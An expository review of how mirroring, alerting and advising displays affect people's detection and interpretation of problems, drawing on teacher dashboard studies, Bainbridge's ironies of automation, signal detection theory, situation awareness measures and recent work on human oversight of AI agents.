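# How alerts and advice on displays affect people's detection and interpretation of problems in automated systems

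## What a monitor has to do and what a display can take over

Many jobs consist of watching over activity that a computer runs or records. Operators in a control room watch a chemical plant, nurses watch the readings of several patients at once, teachers follow a class on a dashboard, and a growing number of people supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The person watching, or monitor, rarely sees the activity directly and in full, and relies on a display instead. Some displays only show data. Others also raise an alert when something looks wrong, and a few suggest what the problem may be or what to do about it. Researchers in education and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how well alerts and advice help people find and understand problems, and what happens when the alerts or advice are wrong.

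In *What information should CSCL teacher dashboards provide*, van Leeuwen, Rummel and van Gog (2019) asked teachers to imagine themselves as a substitute in a third- or fourth-grade class. (CSCL is computer-supported collaborative learning.) The substitute has just explained fractions, and five pairs of children are now solving problems together in a tutoring program. Nobody has a question, so the teacher opens the dashboard, which has six indicators for each pair: assignments completed, attempts per assignment, the chance that the pair is working by trial and error, how much each child talks, how well the pair has mastered each of three skills, and a timeline of activity. The teacher wants to find out quickly whether one of the pairs is in trouble, then return to the class.

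Suppose pair 2 has stopped finishing assignments. The study's fictitious classes include at least two problems that would look like this. In one, the children cannot add two fractions because they have not learned to give them the same denominator, and they need some mathematics explained. In the other, they are stuck in an argument about the answer and need somebody to help them settle it. The talk indicator may give a hint, but it measures only how much sound each laptop picks up, not what the children say.

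### Finding the problem and understanding it

Detection is noticing that pair 2 needs attention, and interpretation is working out what kind of problem the pair has and why it arose. Dashboard researchers took this distinction from work on how teachers learn to watch a classroom. In *Mathematics teachers' "learning to notice" in the context of a video club*, van Es and Sherin (2008) divide noticing into three abilities: identifying what is important in a teaching situation, using knowledge of the context to reason about it, and connecting the particular event to broader principles of teaching and learning. For the third, they borrow the question "What is this a case of?" Detection covers the first ability, and interpretation covers the other two.

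Their video club was a group of teachers who met to discuss clips from their own lessons. In one clip, a class has to find the height of a rectangle from its base and area, and a student named Maria makes a confusing remark about the squares drawn inside it. One teacher points out that the remark is hard to follow. Another thinks Maria only wants to count the squares. A third thinks she wants to work out one column and then double it, which would be a valid method. All three have noticed the same remark, but they still have to work out what Maria was thinking.

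Van Es and Sherin say a teacher should first notice what is significant, then interpret it, and only then decide what to do. When interpreting, they want the teacher to try to understand what happened before judging whether the lesson went well. This order is harder to keep in a classroom, because what teachers know and believe affects what they attend to in the first place, a finding van Es and Sherin report in their own review of earlier research. A teacher who half expects trouble with denominators will look at the skill bars first and may never open the talk indicator.

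Detection has four possible outcomes. If a teacher picks out a pair that is in trouble, that is a hit, and if the teacher passes over such a pair, that is a miss. Picking out a pair that is doing fine is a false alarm, and leaving that pair alone is correct, though usually nobody remarks on it. In two of the eight classes that van Leeuwen and colleagues created, no pair had a problem, so any pair a teacher chose there was a false alarm. Expectation can cause both misses and false alarms. Van Es and Sherin give the examples of a driver who does not expect a deer on the road and sees it too late, and of someone waiting for a guest who hears a doorbell that never rang.

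The same three words apply to a detector, the software that compares data with a standard and raises alerts. Researchers can use counts of these outcomes to work out how well a person or a detector tells problems from non-problems and, separately, how readily each reports a problem. Interpretation is harder to score, because a teacher who walks over to the right pair scores a hit even if the teacher is wrong about what is troubling them.

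### Who does which step

Laying the work out in steps makes it easier to see what a display can take over. *From Mirroring to Guiding* (Soller, Martínez Monés and colleagues, 2005) does this for software that supports students working together. It describes all such software with a single feedback loop, rather like a thermostat's. The software logs what the students do and uses the log to compute indicators, such as how evenly the members of a group take part. These values are then compared with a desired state. If there is a gap, the teacher, the students or the software can propose a remedy, and the next turn of the loop shows whether it worked.

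Van Leeuwen and colleagues restate the loop as four steps: collect data, compare them with the desired state, interpret any deviation, and decide whether to act. Their version makes interpretation a separate step, whereas the original loop splits diagnosis between the comparison and the advice.

The three kinds of display differ in whether a person or a program does each step. Soller and colleagues call this the locus of processing.

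| Step | Mirroring display | Alerting display | Advising display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data and compute indicators | Software | Software | Software |
| Compare with a desired state | Monitor | Software | Software |
| Interpret the deviation | Monitor | Monitor | Software proposes, monitor judges |
| Decide what to do | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor, sometimes with a proposal from the software |

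In the fractions class, the mirroring version shows only the six indicators. The teacher clicks through them at will and judges them against a standard based on experience. The alerting version adds an exclamation mark to the button of a pair that deviates from the others. The advising version also shows the exclamation mark, and it adds a light bulb to that pair's page with a short text that names the type of problem (cognitive, for instance) and then explains it more specifically. Teachers can inspect the data in all three versions, so they can check an exclamation mark or light bulb they doubt.

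Van Leeuwen and Rummel (2022), in *The function of teacher dashboards depends on the amount of time pressure*, arrange the types of dashboard along a spectrum, with intervening dashboards at the far end. An intervening dashboard acts on the students directly, for example by sending an automatic message that encourages a group to ask each other more questions. The teacher then only has to check that the software intervenes sensibly.

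The terms "alerting" and "advising" came later than the loop. Soller and colleagues instead distinguish mirroring tools, metacognitive tools and guiding systems. A metacognitive tool differs slightly from an alerting display because it shows the desired state next to the current one and leaves the comparison to the user. Their review gives the example of a dial for students who are tuning simulated traffic lights together. Needles on the dial show each student's balance of talking to acting, and its colour runs from red to green. The gap is easy to see, but nothing flashes when a needle is in the red, so students notice it only if they look at the dial.

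In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argues that operators of a process with a great many control loops need alarms to get quickly to the right part of the plant. Bainbridge also objects to dials that show the correct value but leave the operator to compare it with the actual one. If a computer can work out the correct values, it should be able to do the comparing too, and an operator who has learned that the values almost never stray will stop looking at them anyway.

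Whoever does the comparing needs a standard, and good standards are hard to find. In the fractions class the standard was the rest of the class, so the rule, taken literally, would raise no alert if all five pairs were equally lost. Plant engineers can often set a fixed band of tolerance, but Bainbridge points out that in a batch process the right value changes during the batch, so a reading that is normal at one time may indicate a fault an hour later. Soller and colleagues concede that the desired state of a collaboration may not be fully known, and that it can change while the students work. They also warn that a classroom tool can draw the teacher towards some groups and away from others that need the help more.

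### Advice about causes and advice about actions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a more general scheme for the same division of labour, intended to help designers decide what to automate and how far. It has four stages, which are information acquisition (gathering and filtering data), information analysis (combining the data into an assessment of the situation), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). In a hospital, software might draw attention to an abnormal heart rhythm, combine it with other signs into a diagnosis, recommend a drug, and run the pump that delivers it. Designers can choose the degree of automation separately for each stage, so a hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to the doctor.

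The two schemes roughly match. Collecting data is acquisition, interpreting a deviation is analysis, and deciding what to do is decision selection. A dashboard that intervenes is carrying out implementation. But the schemes match poorly in two places.

The smaller misfit is that the boundary between acquisition and analysis is unclear. A mirroring display is supposed to leave all the thinking to the monitor, but the trial-and-error indicator in the fractions class combines the speed of the pair's activity with the number of attempts needed. This is a small piece of analysis, and the teacher may not know that the software has done it. Alerts also involve both acquisition and analysis. They direct attention, which is part of acquisition, but the detector must first classify a value as abnormal.

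Van Leeuwen and colleagues define an advising display as one that adds advice about what is happening *or* about what the teacher could do. These are different stages in the four-stage scheme. A text stating that pair 2 has not mastered common denominators is information analysis, while a text telling the teacher to go over common denominators with pair 2 is decision selection. Real systems include both kinds. The light bulb in the fractions class gave the first kind of advice. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found only one earlier advising dashboard for collaborating students, by Chen (2006), and it generated examples of support that the teacher could offer. The guiding systems of Soller and colleagues also propose remedies, such as letting one's partner have control for a while.

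The difference shows when the advice is wrong. Suppose the children in pair 2 understand denominators but are quarrelling. A teacher who has read a claim about the cause can compare it with what is happening at the table, and will soon suspect it is wrong. A teacher who has only an instruction must either guess the diagnosis behind it before checking, or simply follow it. This argument is based on the structure of the task, and experiments are needed to establish whether people do check.

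Bainbridge cites a more detailed list from Thompson (1981) of four things advice can be about: underlying causes, relative importance, the actions available, and how to carry them out. Causes belong to analysis, and so, arguably, does relative importance, meaning which of several problems deserves attention first. The available actions belong to decision selection. Advice on how to carry out an action has no obvious place in the four stages, since the person performs the action by following the machine's procedure. Bainbridge sees little sense in that arrangement when the person contributes nothing else, because the computer could then drive a more reliable device directly.

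### Situation awareness

Human factors researchers use the broader term "situation awareness" for what the monitor is supposed to achieve. In 1988, the engineer Mica Endsley described three levels of it: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next.

Detection and interpretation fit into the first two levels, though not one to one. A monitor who sees that a pair needed nine attempts is using perception, but already needs some understanding to see that nine is too many. The third level has no counterpart in van Es and Sherin's account of noticing, but monitors need it to tell when a pair will recover on its own in two minutes and is best left alone.

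Bainbridge describes this awareness in experienced operators who run a plant by hand. They keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process and will use later, but few raw readings. This awareness takes time to build up, and some operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An alert can replace very little of it. The teacher who walks over to pair 2 because of an exclamation mark has detected the problem correctly but may know nothing else about pair 2 or the other four pairs.

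### Why a person is still watching

Bainbridge gives several reasons why people remain in automated systems, even where software can collect, compare and interpret the data and act on them. Automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human in it. In addition, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for doing them. The two main ones are to watch that the automatic system is working and to take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it is not.

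Automation takes over the easy parts of the job, leaves the operator the rare, hard ones, and makes those harder. Manual skill fades without use. Operators learn about the process by working with it and getting feedback, which they no longer do when they only watch. When they take over, they lack a current picture of the plant, just when something has probably gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for a drifting variable until the drift is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

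Her paper argues from process plants and cockpits. A classroom differs from both because the teacher is there to teach, not to back up the automation, but some of the reasoning still applies. The tutoring program in the fractions class checks answers and gives hints by itself, so the pairs that need the teacher are often those the hints did not help. Van Leeuwen and Rummel note that pairs need support with organising their work and getting along as well as with the mathematics. With many pairs to follow, possibly on different tasks, teachers commonly lose the overview.

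Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect unlikely faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log is a classic remedy for inattention, but it is a weak one because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

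Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. When a computer decides faster than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, which is perhaps too strong for cases where a bad result is easy to recognise. Where a bad result is hard to recognise, she thinks the computer would have to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the steps to find where the disagreement starts.

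## How detection, interpretation and situation awareness are measured

A teacher who picks out every pair of students in trouble may be very perceptive, or may have picked out every pair, in trouble or not. Counting hits cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also count false alarms and use signal detection theory to combine the two counts.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory assumes that every case gives the person monitoring the system some impression of trouble, weak or strong. Cases with a problem give stronger impressions on average, but a few cases without one look worse than a few with one, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The person reports a problem whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is how far the cut-off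 lies from the midpoint between the peaks.

Researchers can estimate the curves and the cut-off, which they cannot observe, from just two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-problems that the monitor reports as problems.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Here are two monitors:

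| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | −½ (0.84 − 0.84) = 0 |
| Monitor B | 95% | 50% | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 | −½ (1.64 + 0) = −0.82 |

They tell problems from non-problems almost equally well. B finds more problems because B is more willing to say "problem", which is what a negative c means.

Scores simpler than d′ can mislead in either direction. Suppose 20 pairs out of 100 are in trouble. Monitor A finds 16 of them and also visits 16 healthy pairs, while monitor B finds 19 and visits 40 healthy pairs. B is better if only hits are counted, but A is far better on the share of correct judgements, with 80% against 59%. Which monitor a school should prefer depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary visit, which d′ does not measure.

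The same ambiguity affects studies of displays. An exclamation mark may help teachers see which pairs are in trouble, which raises d′, or it may just make them more willing to intervene, which lowers c. Either change can increase hits, so researchers can't distinguish the two from hits alone.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%. For example, a teacher who finds all six troubled pairs has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the hits and one case to the total, which gives 6.5 out of 7, or 93%, and to adjust the false alarms in the same way. With so few cases, the result is still rough.

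Counting hits requires knowing which cases were real problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to people who check the outputs of AI systems for inaccuracy and unfairness. A classification can usually be checked against a right answer, but people may disagree about whether an output is unfair, and therefore about the number of hits.

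### Asking people what they know

Researchers measure situation awareness separately because hits and false alarms are a poor measure of it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews, which together cover at least 477 studies, and found 38 different tools. Three of these tools illustrate the main choices a researcher has.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulated task at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks questions. In a simulated fractions class, the researcher might test perception by asking "Which pair has finished the fewest assignments?", comprehension by asking "Is pair 2 stuck on the mathematics or on working together?" and projection by asking "Which pair will need you in the next five minutes?" The simulation then resumes, and the researcher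 later compares the answers with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

According to Moens and colleagues, the published protocol calls for three to five practice trials and no freeze in the first three minutes. Each scenario should then have at least two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart, each lasting no more than two minutes and including about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should also keep the scores for the three levels separate. Bainbridge's experienced operators illustrate why, because they had predictions in mind but few raw readings, so they might do badly on perception and well on projection. Many researchers shorten the procedure, as a study in Estonian classrooms did.

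SAGAT can't be used in a hospital ward or a live control room, because the work there can't be frozen. The questions may also change what they measure, because a teacher who has just been asked about pair 2 will probably watch pair 2 afterwards. Writing the questions takes a detailed analysis of the task, and the result depends on the writer's judgement. Some critics suspect that SAGAT mostly tests memory, but one of the meta-analyses that Moens and colleagues cover found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory.

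In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the researcher asks one question at a time and records the answer and how long it took. The assumption is that someone who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look, and so answers quickly. This suits people who look information up on the display instead of memorizing it. But answering is an extra task, and a slow answer may mean only that the person was busy. Participants may also put a question off until a suitable moment, so SPAM tends to measure awareness during quiet periods, when it is probably at its best.

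The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate, after a task, the demands on their attention (demand), the attention they had to give (supply) and how well they understood the situation (understanding). The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). SART is inexpensive, does not interrupt the task and can be used almost anywhere. Its weakness is that people do not know what they failed to notice, so an operator who missed a fault completely has no reason to give a low rating. Moens and colleagues also report that people who did well on the task may rate their awareness favourably even when it was poor. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation.

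Experts can also observe people monitoring a system and rate their behaviour, which is common in healthcare. In several of these rating schemes, the experts agree less about situation awareness than about other skills such as communication. This is unsurprising, since they can hear communication but have to infer awareness.

### How good the awareness scores are

The largest defence of SAGAT is by its inventor, Endsley (2021), who pooled 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. One test was whether a measure picked up a difference in awareness that researchers had expected to find, for example between two display designs. Endsley calls this "sensitivity", but it is a property of the questionnaire and is unrelated to d′. SAGAT picked up the difference in 94% of the studies and SPAM in 64%. SPAM also interfered with the task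 or raised workload in 40% of the studies that checked. Moens and colleagues give the counts as 6 of 15 studies for SPAM and none of 11 for SAGAT.

The 94% comes from the 64 studies that followed the SAGAT procedure properly. Across all 152 studies the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. A more basic problem is that this way of scoring works only if the expected difference exists. If a new display did nothing for awareness, an accurate measure would find no difference, and its score would drop.

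Endsley, whose paper appeared online in 2019, also reported that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well, although Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as more predictive. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) sharply criticized this part of Endsley's work in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. They showed that Endsley's averages included only those correlations between awareness and performance that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley also scored each paper for predictiveness, and gave the full score to any paper with at least one significant correlation, however many of its other correlations were not significant.

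This is a problem because most papers could earn full marks even if most individual tests failed. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29, a middling value, and a study has 24 participants, which was the median. Each test then has a 41% chance of being significant. The median paper reported three correlations, so its chance of at least one significant result, and therefore full marks, was 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

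Bakdash and colleagues then used all 241 correlations in 38 of Endsley's papers. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 222 of the 241 were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out the figures for another 139 correlations that had evidently been tested.

Endsley made this selection because not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. The argument has some merit, since knowing how much pair 4 talks will not help a teacher explain denominators to pair 2. But researchers have to decide what is relevant before they see the results. If they choose results by statistical significance, a high average is almost guaranteed.

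Bakdash (2021), a meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness scores and performance, with a plausible range for single results from −0.15 to 0.60. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so awareness scores account for roughly 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer synthesis of 87 studies, finds a moderate positive relation.

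The dispute is about how strongly situation awareness is related to performance, and nobody in it reports that the two are unrelated. The critics have the stronger statistical argument. A rise in SAGAT scores is therefore not proof that a display will help people do the job better, and tests of a display should measure job performance as well. An imperfect relationship is to be expected, since a teacher, for example, can understand what the whole class is doing and still have no time to act.

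Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best tool available, although they note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. The recommendation seems fair if the question is only whether someone knew what was going on at a given moment.

### Scoring an explanation

To measure interpretation, researchers usually ask people to say or write what they think is happening, then code the answers. Van Es and Sherin coded the comments in their video club for stance (whether the teacher described an event, judged it or tried to explain it) and specificity (whether the comment was about a particular moment or student or about the class in general). They also recorded whom and what each comment was about, and whether it drew on evidence in the video. The teacher who called Maria's remark hard to follow was judging it, while the two who tried to work out what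 Maria was thinking were interpreting. Both kinds of comment were specific.

The same codes suit teachers' written answers about a dashboard. A teacher who writes "Pair 2 needs help" cites no evidence and explains nothing. A teacher might instead write that pair 2 has stalled after nine attempts, that the skill bar for common denominators is low while the other two are high, and that the children have therefore probably not learned that step. This answer would get the highest score because it cites two indicators, is specific and interprets the evidence.

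Coding requires judgement, so two people usually code the same answers independently. Raw agreement overstates how consistently they code, because they would agree on some answers by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two coders agree on 85% of answers and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63.

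None of this shows that the explanation is right. The children in pair 2 may be quarrelling instead. The two interpretations of Maria's remark contradict each other but get the same marks for stance and specificity. High agreement between coders does not help, because they are judging what the teacher wrote, not what was wrong with the pair.

A good explanation is weak evidence of how people reached a decision, because they may settle on an answer first and look for evidence when asked. Some people also write more than others. When a display gives advice, a teacher can copy the cause and the evidence from it and score very well without having interpreted anything.

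The best protection is to use cases with a known cause, as van Leeuwen and colleagues could do with their fictitious classes, and to score correctness separately from the quality of the reasoning. It also helps to include some cases with wrong advice, because a teacher who repeats it fluently will then score high on reasoning and zero on correctness.

### Where people look

Eye trackers may measure detection more directly, because they record where people look from moment to moment and do not depend on what people say. Researchers mostly count and time fixations, the short periods when the eye is almost still. In *Guiding attention in the classroom* (Daumiller, Böheim and colleagues, 2025), for example, 51 trainee teachers watched about three minutes of video of a mathematics lesson played by a teacher and 14 student actors. The researchers stopped the video early on and asked the trainees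 what goals they would have for the class or for particular students, then tracked their eyes for the rest. Trainees looked more often and for longer at students for whom they had set a goal. Those with goals for the whole class looked at individual students more briefly, which suggests that they spread their attention more evenly.

The study calls this "noticing", which relies on what psychologists call the eye-mind assumption, that where people look indicates what information they select and how long they look indicates how deeply they process it. The assumption is reasonable on average but can fail badly in individual cases. Bainbridge described operators who wrote readings in a log without noticing what they were, though they must have looked at each one. People can also notice a change without looking directly at it, by seeing it in their peripheral vision or hearing it.

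Fixation times are ambiguous as well. *Analysis of Teachers' Visual Behaviour in Classes* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies. Some found that experienced teachers make shorter and more frequent fixations, and the reviewers take this to mean that experts process what they see more quickly. Others found no difference in the number of fixations. So a long fixation might mean that someone is thinking deeply or that a beginner is struggling.

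Comparisons of eye tracking with direct questions also had mixed results. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies using both eye tracking and SAGAT, or a variant of it, found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Most studies try several measures, so the objection to Endsley's "at least one" rule applies here too. Eye tracking at best captures perception and reveals little about comprehension or projection. It is most convincing as evidence that someone missed information. For example, a teacher who never opened or looked at the talk indicator cannot have used it.

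### Workload and confidence

A display may improve detection by making people work harder, so many studies also measure workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare all 15 possible pairs of these scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the overall score is the sum of weight × rating, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

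Workload scores can be low because the display made the work easier or because the person monitoring the system stopped checking it. Researchers therefore need to interpret workload together with detection and awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

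*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses NASA-TLX and SART to study how people supervise autonomous ground and air vehicles. The pairing is convenient, but both are self-ratings, and SART already includes a question about demand. Some studies have found that the two scores correlate, so their results are not fully independent.

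Confidence is another self-rating, and it is useful when researchers compare it with accuracy. People rate how sure they are of each judgement, usually as a percentage. They are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right in about 90% of the cases where they say 90%. Someone who claims 90% confidence in each of ten judgements but gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

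Confidence ratings help in deciding which judgements to check again only if confidence is higher when the monitor is right than when the monitor is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A monitor who reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't show which judgements are more likely to be wrong. Confidence in "no problem" judgements is also worth examining separately, because nobody goes back to look when the monitor is confident in a miss.

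In the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, people answer factual questions about the situation and say how sure they are of each answer. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people with higher scores on SART, a self-rating scale, were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Although this is only one study, it fits their view that self-ratings mainly measure confidence. They still see some value in such ratings, because someone monitoring a system who knows what information they lack can look for it.

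### Measures proposed for overseeing AI

People who write about human oversight of AI have started to borrow these measures, partly because the law now requires oversight but gives little guidance on how to test it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to interpret outputs correctly and stay aware of their own automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum say the standards for testing compliance are still being developed.

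*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists from several disciplines at a seminar proposed measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and what the long-term outcomes are. Of these measures, following the protocol is easily the weakest evidence, because a person can approve every output according to the protocol and never find an error.

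Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three possible meanings of "effective" oversight, each of which needs a different test. If the person only has to take over when the AI fails, researchers should measure situation awareness at the moment of handover and the person's performance afterwards. If the person has to catch errors, hits and false alarms are the natural measures. Under the most demanding meaning, the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. To test that, researchers also have to test each alone and count the correct outputs that the person made wrong.

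For AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, cognitive load and recovery, and warns against treating an approval button alone as oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists similar conditions: situation awareness, a system whose behaviour the operator can predict, enough time to intervene and a manageable load. Time is the main addition to the older measures. It matters because a monitor who finds an agent's mistake after the agent has sent the money scores a hit for detection but is too late to stop the payment.

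Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, combined several of these measures in one experiment. Thirty-six people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail visibly in others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the rest. The researchers recorded gaze, heart signals, cursor movements and use of the interface, asked participants about their own oversight, and noted whether they found and fixed the defect. This let the researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how vigilant people felt), behavioural oversight (what they did) and effective oversight (whether their checks were able to reveal the problem and did reveal it).

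The three diverged, and people were often very confident while missing a silent defect. Activity was also a poor indicator of detection. Some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others came across evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed, which would look like very active oversight in an interaction log.

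The researchers could count misses only because they had planted the defects. In ordinary work there is no record of the errors everyone missed, so an organisation that wants to measure its miss rate has to plant faults or have experts re-examine a sample of approved outputs. Planted faults can distort the result, because people who meet several in one session may begin to expect them and report problems more readily than they normally would.

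## Displays that only show data

A mirroring display only shows data. Designers choose the indicators, software adds up the raw records, and someone decides how the results should look on the screen. The person monitoring the display then has to compare the cases and pick out the odd one. A problem can get lost at any of these steps.

### Choosing indicators and adding them up

Designers mostly choose to display what software can count, which is often not quite what the person monitoring wants to know. The talk indicator in the fractions class, for example, registered only sound. A pair that talks a lot may be working on the assignment, arguing about the answer or chatting about the weekend, and a quiet pair may be lost or concentrating. The teacher has to look at other indicators or walk over to find out which. People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem with traces, since a long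 list of steps can come from thorough work or from repeated attempts that make no progress.

Inactivity is just as ambiguous. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics classes that use tutoring software, and counted a student as idle after two minutes without interacting with the program. A student working on paper or listening to a neighbour's explanation would therefore count as idle. One of the nine teachers they interviewed would check with a student who looked confused before assuming the student was idle.

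Some problems become visible only when software adds up the records. At any moment, somebody in a group is typing less than the rest, so it takes a total over the whole lesson to show that one student is doing less than the others. But a total doesn't show the order of events. A student who worked hard for ten minutes and then gave up can have the same total as one who has contributed slowly throughout, though only the first needs a visit from the teacher.

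### Laying out the results and comparing cases

Teachers can notice different things in the same answers, depending on how a dashboard arranges them. Levy, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High school physics teachers' professional noticing*, showed ten experienced teachers three dashboards of their own students' results on a questionnaire about charged particles in a magnetic field. The first was a coloured grid with a row for each student and a column for each question. The second sorted the students into five groups, each with similar strengths and difficulties, which an algorithm had identified from the answers of about 300 students. The third kept these groups and added short descriptions of what each group knew or found hard, such as drawing vectors in three dimensions.

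When the teachers used the grid to describe their students' performance, about two-thirds of their statements were about individual students, and most were about success on particular questions. With the groups, 28 of 31 statements were about success on the whole questionnaire. The teachers apparently read the groups as a ranking, although the algorithm had sorted students by what they found difficult as well as by how much they got right. With the descriptions, 23 of 32 statements were about what students understood. Nine of the ten teachers mentioned specific pieces of knowledge, which only two had done with the other dashboards.

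The descriptions go beyond mirroring because the physics education experts who wrote them had already done part of the interpreting. Every teacher also saw the dashboards in the same order and had to explain what each one added to the last, which encourages people to talk about whatever is new. The study is therefore decent evidence that teachers pick up what a dashboard spells out, but weaker evidence of what they would notice on an ordinary day. Yerushalmi, Chen and Alexandron are less optimistic in *Teachers' Noticing of data Presented by a Learning Analytic Tool*, a 2025 conference summary of interviews with ten teachers about the same tool. They report that teachers had difficulty noticing the information unique to the tool.

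Colours can also hide differences. In the group dashboards, a question was green if 80% of the group had answered it correctly, red if 80% had failed it, and pink otherwise. A question that 75% of a group got right therefore looked the same as one that 75% got wrong.

In *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation*, teachers thought aloud while monitoring online groups. Those who were worse at reading charts gave shallower interpretations, but chart-reading skill was not significantly associated with how often teachers completed the tasks successfully.

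The class average is a convenient standard for spotting unusual groups, but a single outlier can distort it. Suppose four groups have written 200 words each and a fifth has pasted in 800 words from a source. The average is 320, so all four groups that did their own writing are below it.

Teachers also compare the data with what they already know about their students. The teachers Levy and colleagues interviewed attributed surprising results to anxiety, a bad mood, an unclear diagram, a technical fault or a friend on the phone. Such explanations will often be right, and a teacher who knows the class can catch errors in the data. But relying on prior knowledge also makes it easy to dismiss a real problem in a student the teacher believes is good at physics.

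### Two experiments with replayed lessons

*Supporting teachers in guiding collaborating students* (van Leeuwen, Janssen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether mirroring displays improve detection. The experiment used replayed recordings of secondary-school students working in small groups on an assignment about the Second World War and the Cold War, chatting online as they wrote. Van Leeuwen's doctoral thesis, *Teacher Regulation of CSCL* (2015), gives a full account of this experiment and a follow-up.

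The 28 participants were 11 teachers and 17 student teachers. Each watched four eight-minute excerpts, with five groups in each excerpt. They could read the chats and texts and send the groups messages, but the students could not reply. Half the participants also had two displays. A pie chart showed each member's share of a group's typing, and a line beside each chat moved left when the students disagreed and right when they agreed. After each excerpt, participants scored every group from 1 to 10 for participation and for discussion.

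The pie charts seem to have helped participants notice unequal participation. Participants who had the charts gave groups with unequal participation significantly lower participation scores than the other groups in all four rounds, while participants without them did so in only two. In the last round, participants with the charts gave the unequal groups an average score of 4.9 and the others 7.4, while participants without them gave both an average of 5.4. However, each condition had only 14 people, and the comparison is indirect because it counts significant results in each condition instead of testing the two conditions against each other.

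The displays may also have prevented unwarranted suspicion. Over the four rounds, participants without the displays became stricter in judging the participation of healthy groups, while those with them became more lenient.

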